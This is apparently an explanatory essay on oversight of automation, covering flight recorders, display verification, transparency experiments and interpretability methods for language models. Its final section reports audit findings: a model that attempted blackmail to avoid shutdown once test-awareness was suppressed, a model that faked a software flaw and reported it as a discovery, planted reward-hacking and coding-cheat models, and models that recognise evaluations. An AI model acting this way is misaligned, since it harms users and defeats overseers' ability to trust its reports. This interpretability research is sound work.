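Recorders let overseers examine a system's state after an event. Under US rules, an airliner built since August 2002 must record at least 88 kinds of flight data and keep the last 25 hours. The data include the positions of the pilots' controls and of the control surfaces on the wings and tail, so investigators can compare what the crew commanded with what the aircraft did. They also include the autopilot and autothrottle modes.

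US rules required cockpit voice recorders to keep only two hours of audio when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. Nobody stopped the recorder in time, so it recorded over the sound of the accident. In May 2024 Congress ordered an increase to 25 hours, with a 2030 deadline for airliners already in service. Europe has required 25 hours on large new airliners since the early 2020s. Pilots' unions objected because they feared that employers or others would misuse the longer recordings.

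Ships have similar equipment, called voyage data recorders. For those installed since July 2014, international standards require a protected capsule that keeps at least 48 hours of data and another store on board that keeps 30 days.

A recorder can fail along with the system it records. Both recorders on Jeju Air Flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the aircraft crashed in South Korea in December 2024. US rules now require the voice recorder on a newly built airliner to have its own power supply that lasts about ten minutes. Recording what the display showed, as well as the underlying readings, is also useful because investigators may otherwise know the system's true state but not what the operators believed.

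### Proving that a display shows enough

In 2002, Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion published a way to check whether a display gives its user enough information. Their paper, *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, models the machine and the user's understanding of it separately. The machine model contains every state and transition, including automatic transitions. The user model contains only what the user can learn from the display and the manual. The analyst runs both models together and searches for a combination of states in which the user's prediction is wrong.

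An invented pump with one button shows how the search works. The manual tells users to press the button to start the pump and press it again to stop it. The real machine has four states:

| State | Panel | Effect of pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | STOPPED | Starts in manual mode |
| Manual | RUNNING | Stops |
| Automatic | RUNNING | Changes to fast |
| Fast | FAST | Stops |

When the flow becomes steady, the pump switches from manual to automatic by itself, and the panel still shows RUNNING. The search begins with the pump stopped and follows every possible event:

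1. The user presses the button and expects RUNNING. The pump enters manual mode and the panel shows RUNNING, so the prediction is right.
2. The flow steadies and the pump enters automatic mode. The panel does not change, and neither does the user's belief.
3. The user presses the button and expects STOPPED. The pump speeds up.

The search has found an error that a tester who always stopped the pump quickly would miss. Even an accurate manual can't fix it, because a user who sees RUNNING and needs to stop the pump still can't tell whether the button will stop it or speed it up.

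The general condition is short. Let d(s) be what the panel shows in state s, let N(s, a) be the state that follows when the user takes action a, and let U be the user's prediction. For someone who relies on the panel alone, the display is sufficient if

d(N(s, a)) = U(d(s), a)

for every state the machine can reach and every action. If two states look the same but the same action leads to different displays, no prediction rule U can satisfy the condition.

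The designer can fix the pump by splitting RUNNING into MANUAL and AUTOMATIC, or by making the button stop the pump in both modes and adding a separate button for high speed that also works the same way in both. With the second fix, the two modes can safely share one label, because the user can predict what either button does without knowing the mode. Heymann and Degani later developed an algorithm that uses this principle to find the simplest sufficient display. The test for missing information can therefore also identify information to leave out.

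What users need to know also depends on their task. A mechanic with a hand in the pump may need to know whether it can change speed by itself, even if the person pressing the button does not. The analyst has to specify these needs before the search begins.

The search covers every case in the model, which no set of simulator trials can do. But the number of states doubles with each independent on-off setting. A machine with 20 settings has about a million combinations, which a computer can search easily. With 50 it has about 10¹⁵, and the analyst has to simplify the model. The result also holds only if the model of the machine is correct, including the ways the machine can fail, and if users understand the machine as the manual describes it and look at the display. Sarter and Woods found that experienced pilots often had gaps in their knowledge of the automation, so a display that passes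 the check can still confuse them.

### Testing the display on operators

Designers have to watch people use the display. *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms* (Boring and Lau, 2015) describes the process that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects. The plant's owner selects a range of operating conditions, checks the design against the operators' tasks, tests it with professional crews in a full-scale simulator, and resolves the problems that turn up.

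Boring and Lau criticize the industry for concentrating on the final simulator test. They want evaluation to begin early in the design and to combine several kinds of evidence, such as expert reviews and operators' advice. They admit that the available methods may not be as conclusive as regulators need.

Simulator tests are good at finding bad displays but poor at proving that a display is safe. If six crews all handle an emergency correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of crews would fail takes 299 successes in a row, and no plant has that many crews to spare.

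### What to leave out

If an operator needs one second for each reading, a panel with 60 readings takes a minute to scan, and with twice as many readings the operator sees each one half as often. To avoid adding to the crew's workload, FAA guidance compiled by the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) limits cockpit announcements to those relevant to operating the aircraft.

More instruments also mean more failures. If each sensor fails once in 100 years on average, a plant with 1,000 sensors will have about ten failures a year. Each failure can produce a false reading that the crew has to recognise. A new display might also disturb the equipment it monitors. When the NRC reviewed one plant's safety parameter display, a screen that summarises the plant's safety status, it therefore checked that electrical faults could not spread from the display to the safety systems.

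Practical limits affect what regulators can demand. The NRC at first wanted the new core-cooling instruments in place by January 1981, but it moved the deadline back a year because most plants could not get the equipment in time and the proposed methods of measuring water level still needed development. It also relaxed the standards for computer displays, which did not have to be earthquake-proof as long as they worked 99 percent of the time (all but about 88 hours a year). The NRC accepted this because plants would also have other, fully qualified displays of core cooling.

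Upgrades remained expensive decades later. Boring and Lau reported in 2015 that most US nuclear control rooms still used analogue or mechanical equipment. The old instruments had been very reliable, and digital replacements might wear out or become obsolete sooner. Boring and Lau expected the main benefit of upgrading to be better operator performance, but a poorly designed digital display could make performance worse.

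Omissions from a summary display are especially important because operators may not look beyond it. In the same review of a safety parameter display, the NRC found the selection of readings generally adequate for a wide range of events. But it asked for a direct indication of whether the containment was isolated, meaning that the valves in the pipes through its walls were closed. Without one, the display could look the same whether or not radioactive material had an open path out of the building.

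## Do people decide better when they can see more?

In experiments, researchers give people the same task with more or less information about the automation, and record how well and how quickly they decide. Accidents don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun one with a better display to see whether it would have saved the crew.

Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles published between 2000 and the start of 2021 for such experiments and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. In six of these, people accepted or rejected a machine's proposals. In five they supervised a machine and could step in, and in the other six they only watched.

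The results tended to favour transparency when people judged proposals or supervised. In three studies, people became better at both accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones. Others found no difference in accuracy, and none found a decline. Only two of the 17 studies recorded a higher workload. There is little evidence about people who only watched, because only one study of them measured performance.

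The results for situation awareness were mixed, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. In one experiment, people did better on factual questions asked while the simulation was frozen, but they did not rate their own awareness higher on a questionnaire. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may measure confidence rather than awareness.

This trend comes from counting studies and doesn't show how much transparency helps, because the studies reported their statistics too unevenly for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect. Nine of the 17 used military tasks, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve tested non-experts, typically students or local volunteers, who may use a display quite differently from someone who has worked with one for years.

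### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the most realistic experiments in the review, which tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Skraaning and Jamieson later worked with other researchers to draw lessons for nuclear plants from the 737 MAX.

Their first two experiments dealt with automation that controls individual components, such as a controller that adjusts a valve or an interlock that prevents a pump from starting. The transparent version showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, with extra displays for the controllers and spoken messages about what the automation had done. Crews with this version responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations in the process, completed more of their goals and found the work less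 complex. Operators rated their situation awareness higher with this version only in the second experiment, where the messages also gave the reason for a failure, which the messages in the first experiment had left out.

In the third experiment, a single automated agent carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. Some crews had dedicated displays that showed which step the agent had reached, what it had done and what it would do next. Others had to infer this from the plant's readings. The displays made no difference to crews' awareness, workload or achievement of goals, but crews with them detected fewer deviations in the process and made fewer checks of their own.

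Van de Merwe and colleagues offer two explanations. Operators may lack the capacity to follow both a plant and the agent running it, and the separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The experiments cannot show how much each contributed, because the type of automation and the layout of the information changed together. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about assuming the benefits extend to agents. But the drop in detection is a warning, because an operator can know exactly which step an agent has reached and still miss what that step is doing to the plant.

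### A task with good and bad advice

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly used one task to study how people treat a machine's advice. The participant chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Conditions along the route, such as rain, affect these factors, and each mission weights them differently. A program called the Recommender proposes a vehicle, and the participant accepts it or picks the other one. The Recommender sometimes overlooks a condition or miscalculates its effect.

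In an invented mission, travel time counts for 80 percent of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 30 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 35, but rain on the first route adds 10 minutes, so vehicle 2 is better. The Recommender doesn't account for the rain and proposes vehicle 1.

With low transparency, the participant sees the advice and how the Recommender weighted the three factors. The display doesn't show how it calculated its figures, so to check the advice the participant has to find the rain on the map and do the sum. With high transparency, bar graphs also show the Recommender's figure for each vehicle, with a symbol above the bar for every condition it included. Someone who compares the graph with the map can quickly see that the rain symbol is missing. But someone who looks only at the graph sees 30 minutes against 35, with a green border around the shorter bar, which makes the bad advice look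 well supported.

### Separating better judgement from more agreement

To tell whether people judge advice better or simply accept more of it, the researchers use signal detection theory. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts (the hit rate), and F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The correct rejection rate is 1 − F. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

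Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is sensitivity, or how well the person tells correct advice from wrong. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. The second, c, is bias, and a negative value means the person leans towards agreeing. A person who accepts 84 percent of correct advice and 16 percent of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts 93 percent of correct advice and 31 percent of wrong advice also has a d′ of about 2 but a c of about −0.5, because they tell correct advice from wrong equally well but accept more of both.

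In the first experiment of their 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 73 students the task with advice that was right 80 percent of the time. High transparency raised the rate at which participants accepted correct advice (the hit rate) from 0.88 to 0.92. It also made them more inclined to agree with advice in general (c moved from −0.30 to −0.48). Their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (sensitivity) did not reliably change. They rejected incorrect advice least often with high transparency, although the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

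The hit rates and values of c imply correct rejection rates of roughly 0.72 with low transparency and 0.67 with high. These are estimates, because averages across people do not fit the formulas exactly. Over 100 missions, 80 of them with correct advice, they would give:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 70.4 | 73.6 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
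| Right decisions, out of 100 | 84.8 | 87.0 |

With high transparency, average accuracy rises by about two points, but participants accept one more piece of wrong advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Participants reject good advice 3.2 fewer times for every extra time they accept bad advice. If accepting bad advice does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, people would do better with the display that shows less.

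The drop in correct rejections might be due to chance, in which case high transparency was simply better. Average accuracy alone could not show whether the drop was real, and it would hide the mistakes that matter most if operators are there to catch the machine's errors.

### When sensitivity improves too

An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Among the 64 who received no other help, high transparency had these effects:

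| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Participants also leaned towards agreement here. By the formulas above, that shift alone would have lowered correct rejections by about six percentage points. But participants were also better at telling good advice from bad, which offset the drop, so they accepted more good advice and no more bad advice. Over 100 missions, the number of right decisions would rise from about 82 to 86 or 87.

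Those figures are less impressive given that the same students chose the right vehicle 84 percent of the time during training, before they had any advice. An aid that was right 75 percent of the time may therefore not have helped them until it also showed its reasoning. The comparison is rough because the training lasted only 20 missions and always came first.

The other 67 students also saw the Recommender's confidence level. They knew it was right 90 percent of the time when "highly confident" and 60 percent when "somewhat confident". They accepted more advice when confidence was high, but caught only 64 percent of the wrong advice in those cases, compared with 74 percent when confidence was lower. Overall, they did no better than students who never saw the labels. Even with high transparency, the extra trust led them to miss errors.

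Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe an experiment on in-flight icing in which pilots who saw an automated aid's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

### What the vehicle experiments show together

In the 2025 paper, the researchers were partly trying to find out why the benefit had shrunk. In the first experiment, high and low transparency alternated unpredictably, and participants could study each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared. The researchers suspected that both had weakened the effect. For the second experiment, with 88 new students, they removed the preview and kept each level of transparency in its own block of 50 missions.

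High transparency again raised the hit rate and this time also sped up decisions, but it did not change the correct rejection rate. Sensitivity seemed to improve, although the overall test narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). In the first block, the displays did not differ on any of these measures. By the last block, people with high transparency had a higher hit rate and better sensitivity, and they decided faster. People seem to need practice to benefit from a fuller display, and a short trial of a new interface would not give them enough.

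Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments on the task. On average, high transparency improved hit rates and sensitivity, sped up decisions, reduced perceived workload and increased trust. It also made people more biased towards agreeing with the advice, and did not reliably help them reject wrong advice. The pooled result is stronger evidence than any single experiment, but it comes from one research group and one task. A 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others had worse results, with more automation bias, fewer correct rejections and poorer sensitivity when transparency increased.

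People with more information recognise good advice more often, which supports the case for transparency where operators leave a capable machine unused. However, they have not become reliably better at catching bad advice, which is what accident investigators usually wish an operator had done.

### Reliable advice and careless checking

According to the automation conundrum, people scrutinise a machine less as it becomes more reliable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transparency could prevent this. The 193 participants used a Recommender that was reliable on either 65 or 90 percent of missions. Some saw its final figures, and others also saw how it had calculated them.

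Participants had to choose a vehicle and decide whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The researchers counted a hit only if a participant accepted the right vehicle and judged the information correctly, so people could not score well by assuming the advice was right. Participants who saw only the final figures scored fewer hits with the less reliable Recommender than with the more reliable one. Those who also saw the calculations did about equally well with both, which suggests that they were judging the specific advice rather than relying only on the Recommender's reputation.

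Even when participants could see the calculations, they rejected wrong advice less often if the Recommender was more reliable. Their correct rejection rate was 0.65 with the more reliable Recommender and 0.76 with the less reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues think they probably checked less closely because the advice was usually right. The evidence is only suggestive, because the overall test for an interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant (p = 0.12) and nobody tracked where participants looked.

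Reviewing operators' eye movements might show whether they misunderstood the explanation or never read it. This matters for design because clearer graphics could help operators who misread the display but not those who had stopped looking at it.

### Information without a recommendation

If a recommendation makes people careless, a designer could show only the analysis. Supporters of this approach argue that people think harder when the decision is their own. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' (2025) *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, 142 students did the vehicle task both with and without a recommendation. The recommendation was right on 82.5 percent of missions.

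People examined the information slightly more carefully when they weren't given a recommendation. They correctly judged whether it was accurate 94 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent when they were given one. But they made worse decisions, choosing the right vehicle 85 percent of the time without a recommendation and 89 percent with one.

The extra information significantly improved choices when participants also had a recommendation, but not when they had none. However, a direct test found no significant difference between the two effects (p = 0.28). The experiment therefore does not prove that the information is useless without a recommendation, though it also does not support leaving the recommendation out.

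In the same experiment, showing more information sometimes led to faster decisions. Students who saw only the system's final figures took 19.9 seconds to make a correct decision. Those who also saw the steps of the calculation took 15.7 seconds, perhaps because simple symbols meant they didn't have to reconstruct it. Students with no extra information were fastest, at 14.2 seconds. How much readers have to work out seems to matter as much as how many items a display contains.

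### Letting people ask for more

Another way to avoid overload is to let people open the fuller display when they want it. People who ask for an explanation might also read it more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues gave participants this choice on 50 missions in their 2025 experiments.

Participants chose high transparency on only 41 percent of missions, although it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. Thirty-three of the 161 participants never chose it. In the first experiment, people asked for it more on missions they expected to be hard, but not significantly more on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

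Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed display, and in the first experiment it made the work feel harder. The researchers could not tell whether people asked too rarely, because the missions on which they asked were also harder. Still, an explanation behind a button helps only people who suspect they need it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not suspect that their position was wrong, so they would have had little reason to press such a button.

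### Army aviators and a panel about workload

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, recommends showing less by default. The study tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: steering a moving circle onto a target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. Automation could take over a task when a computer model estimated that the aviator was overloaded.

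In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. In the opaque condition, aviators saw only the switches for each task. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested handing over a task and left the choice to the aviator, or made the change itself. Each of the four combinations ran for ten minutes.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent panel increased workload, with worse multitasking and worse monitoring of the warning lights. They also conclude that aviators understood the situation better, and could project it better, without the panel. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handovers, and transparency on demand. But the averages in their own report do not fit most of this account. Combining the two handover methods gives:

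| Measure | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Only the comprehension scores favour the opaque display. The researchers reversed the scores for multitasking and warning lights so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which could have led to a misreading. That would not explain the projection result, because they did not reverse those scores. Unless they resolve the discrepancy, the study is weak support for hiding information from pilots.

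The panel also differed from the displays in the vehicle experiments in that it explained why the automation would take over a task but did not help pilots judge whether the automation was performing it correctly. A pilot could understand every threshold on the panel and still not know that the automation had tuned the radio to the wrong channel. The clearer finding is that aviators showed better comprehension when they decided on the handovers themselves, with either display.

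### Explanations from machine-learning aids

A person can redo the Recommender's arithmetic, but a machine-learning aid learns patterns from data, so an explanation of its output is usually a simplification, such as a list of the most influential inputs or a highlight on the words that influenced a classification.

Early experiments on explaining models to their users were discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model weighted each feature were better at predicting its output when it used only two features. But those who could see the weights were worse at correcting the model when it made a large error on an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers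 suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing how odd the apartment was.

The same year, Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations on beer and book reviews and on questions from a law school entrance test. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they chose aids that were about as accurate as the people using them, so each could correct the other. Explanations made people more likely to accept the aid's answer whether it was right or wrong. They did not improve joint accuracy more than showing only the aid's answer and confidence did.

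In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI aid did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so most predate aids that can answer in fluent prose and justify the answer at length.

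Research has found that people show a similar tendency to agree with language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. People relied more on the model's responses, both correct and incorrect, when they included supporting explanations. They relied less on incorrect responses when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency. These explanations were part of the model's answer, though, not a record of how it had reached that answer.

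Many newer models do produce such a record, or something that looks like one, by writing out their reasoning before they answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people understand this reasoning. They asked participants which step in a model's reasoning had influenced a later step, and compared the answers with tests on the model itself. Participants were right about 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

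This experiment tested people's understanding, not their decisions. A reader might misjudge which steps mattered and still spot a false statement in the text, and an automated monitor might do better than a person. But the result is a problem for anyone who expects to understand a model's behaviour just by reading its reasoning, because the dependencies that readers infer between steps may not match those in the text.

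### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave a more hopeful account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Earlier explanations had often failed because reading one took about as much work as doing the task, or because the task was so easy that people could check the answer without help.

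The argument fits in a short inequality. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and k the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > k

Suppose that undoing a mistake takes five minutes and a check catches 80 percent of errors. If one piece of advice in ten is wrong, each check saves an average of 24 seconds of rework, so an explanation that takes 15 seconds to verify is worth checking. If only one in fifty is wrong, the average saving falls below five seconds, and verifying the same explanation takes longer than it saves. By this measure, people who check a reliable machine less may be acting sensibly, even though more of its rare errors get through.

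Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI aid that suggested which exit was correct and was sometimes wrong. Explanations did not reduce overreliance on the aid in easy mazes. In harder mazes they did, provided the explanation made a wrong answer easy to see, for instance by drawing a path that ran through a wall. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned a larger reward.

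In each of the favourable cases, people could compare the explanation with something outside it: the walls in the maze, the map in the vehicle task, and the sources for factual claims in the language-model experiment. An explanation that offers no such comparison may make agreeing easier without making checking easier, which would account for the extra acceptance that Bansal and colleagues saw.

It is less clear how stakes affect decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment on a similar vehicle task in which higher risk made people check more and reject more wrong advice. Their own first experiment raised the risk in the same way, but this affected neither the choice of display nor accuracy. The students may not have worried about getting a smaller bonus, so we can infer little from this experiment about an operator whose mistake could destroy an aircraft.

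## What is the state of an AI model, and can its internals be read?

The obvious way to check an AI model's explanation of its answer is to compare it with the computation that produced the answer. The model's developer can record that computation in full, but the record is hard to read.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions, such as sending an email or running code. Five things make up the state of a deployed agent:

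- its weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, which rarely change while the agent is in use
- its context, the text the model is working from, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output
- its activations, the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes the context
- its stored memory, such as notes that it can reload in a later session
- the tools and accounts it can reach, with its permissions on each.

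Suppose two companies use the same model to handle invoices, and both receive the same invoice. The first company's agent can only draft payments, so it leaves a draft. The second company's agent can send up to £10,000, and its memory holds a note from last month that the supplier is pre-approved, so it sends the money. An overseer who examined only the weights and the invoice would find no difference between the two agents.

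Activations add no new information to this list, because a developer who has kept the weights and the context can recompute them. They are still worth reading because they hold the intermediate results between the input text and the output text.

### A complete record that nobody can read

The developer of a language model can read every number inside it but generally doesn't know what the numbers mean. Reactor operators, by contrast, usually know what each instrument measures but may lack a reading they need, as at Three Mile Island.

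An AI model computes a vector, or list of numbers called activations, for each token at each of its layers, which are successive stages of processing. With 80 layers and 5,000 numbers in each vector, a context of 10,000 tokens produces 4 billion activations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the inside of such a system as "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

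In control theory, a model like this is perfectly observable because its developer can measure the whole state directly. But a file of raw activations meets only the first of the five conditions for preventing harm, because it tracks the state exactly but nobody understands it. For most commercial models, only the developer can record activations, so customers and regulators see just the text unless the developer shares more.

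The simplest way to read the numbers would be to find out what each one stands for. This partly worked in early image-recognition models, where researchers found single units that responded to cars or wheels. But Amodei reports that most units in language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. In what researchers call superposition, the model represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units. The meaning therefore lies in combinations of numbers, which correspond to directions in the space of possible vectors.

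### Reading one property with a probe

A linear probe is a small formula that estimates whether an activation vector h has some chosen property, for instance whether the statement the model has just produced is false:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching number in w and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the total z into a probability between 0 and 1. To build the probe, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, record h each time, and adjust w and b until p is high for false statements and low for true ones.

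For a two-entry vector h, let w = (2, 2) and b = −2. If h = (1, 1), the total is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 and p is 0.88, so the probe signals a probable falsehood. If h = (0, 0), the total is −2 and p is 0.12.

Suppose the first number in h rises when the statement is false, and the second rises when the model is disobeying an instruction. If the instructions in the training examples always asked for the truth, every false statement was also disobedient, so only (1, 1) and (0, 0) occurred. If a user then orders the model to state a falsehood and it complies, h = (1, 0) and the first probe gives p = 0.5, which doesn't indicate whether the statement is false. Another probe, with w = (0, 4) and b = −2, scores the same as the first on the training examples but gives this falsehood a p of only 0.12, because it measures disobedience. Similarly, the lamp at Three Mile Island showed a command that usually matched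 the valve's position.

### Splitting a vector into features

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without a list of properties. It learns a large set of directions d1, d2 and so on, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a1·d1 + a2·d2 + … + an·dn

Almost all the amounts a are zero for any one vector. A common training method minimises

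(error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (a1 + a2 + … + an)

where the amounts cannot be negative and λ sets how heavily to penalise using more of them. For example, let h be (3, 4) and let the available directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three of the first plus four of the second rebuilds h exactly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five of the third also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the description that uses a single direction.

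Researchers call each direction a feature. To label one, a person or another AI model reads the passages where it is strongest and guesses what they have in common. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3 percent of them.

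A feature's label is a hypothesis and can be wrong in the same way as a probe. A feature that someone labels "deception" might also respond to harmless acting. Anthropic has examined a case of this kind, which one of its system cards calls an "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

### Changing the activation to test the readout

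Even a readout that tracks the right property may not show what drives the model's behaviour, because a model can represent information without using it for the task at hand. To find out, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. With v a direction of length 1, they can add some of it (steering) or take it out (ablation):

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v·h)v

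For instance, ablating the direction (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Anthropic used steering to amplify a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran many such tests on Anthropic's models. They first built a new readout called the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations would change the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation vector by J and passing the result through the model's output step gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that activation tends to make the model produce at some point.

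When the model had to complete a sentence saying how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

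A large enough change in almost any direction might disturb a model, so the tests needed a control. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part made of lens directions and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. In a task where the model named an item it had been told to think of, swapping the lens part put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent, although the remainder held about 93 percent of the variation in the original vector.

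In the most instructive test, the model was given passages of Spanish text, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the question was which language the passage was in, or who was a famous author in that language. When the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone monitoring the readout would have been right about the language every time, but wrong to conclude that the word was controlling the continuation.

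The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When a model continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have represented the length. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, but they did when the model was asked for the length directly. Typically only about 25 lens directions were active at any one point, and they never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readout was mostly noise.

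These experiments used a company's own models, whose activations outsiders cannot record. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a modest start on independent checking.

### What developers find when they look

Developers now use internal readouts in safety audits, mainly to look for assessments that don't appear in a model's text. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as a company's email assistant and finds messages showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, Gurnee and colleagues found "leverage", "threat" and "survival" in the lens readout. They also found "fake" and "fictional".

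To see whether those last words mattered, they ablated the directions for "fake", "fictional" and other words related to testing. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. The model did not attempt blackmail in the other 167 runs, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on signs of a test, but a standard evaluation would have reported a blackmail rate of zero.

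During an audit of Opus 4.6, a readout of the model's internals showed a deception as it began. After failing to find a flaw in a piece of software, the model decided to plant a fake one and report it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception.

The lens also revealed flaws that researchers had planted. They had trained one model to exploit biases in the automated scoring used in its training and to hide that aim. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in its readouts even on questions as simple as "What is 17 times 23?" and never appeared in those of a comparison model. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know them would have had to pick them out of a list of 25 words, most of them ordinary ones such as "assistant" and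 "chat". A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its readouts contained words such as "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary coding requests but showed no such signal on other subjects, so an auditor who chatted with it without asking for code would have missed the problem.

Recent system cards suggest that models often represent internally that they are being tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found that suppressing such representations in Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. He expects later models to tell tests from real use more reliably and to mention it less often. If he is right, evaluators will depend more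 on internal readouts, because models' written output will show less often that they have recognised a test.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of this work, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's analysts mathematically estimated how much each feature affected the output and used the estimates to pick out the important ones. Accurate labels like these would be very useful to an overseer, but the tests on lie detectors show how easily a plausible label can be wrong.

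### Lie detectors that detect something else

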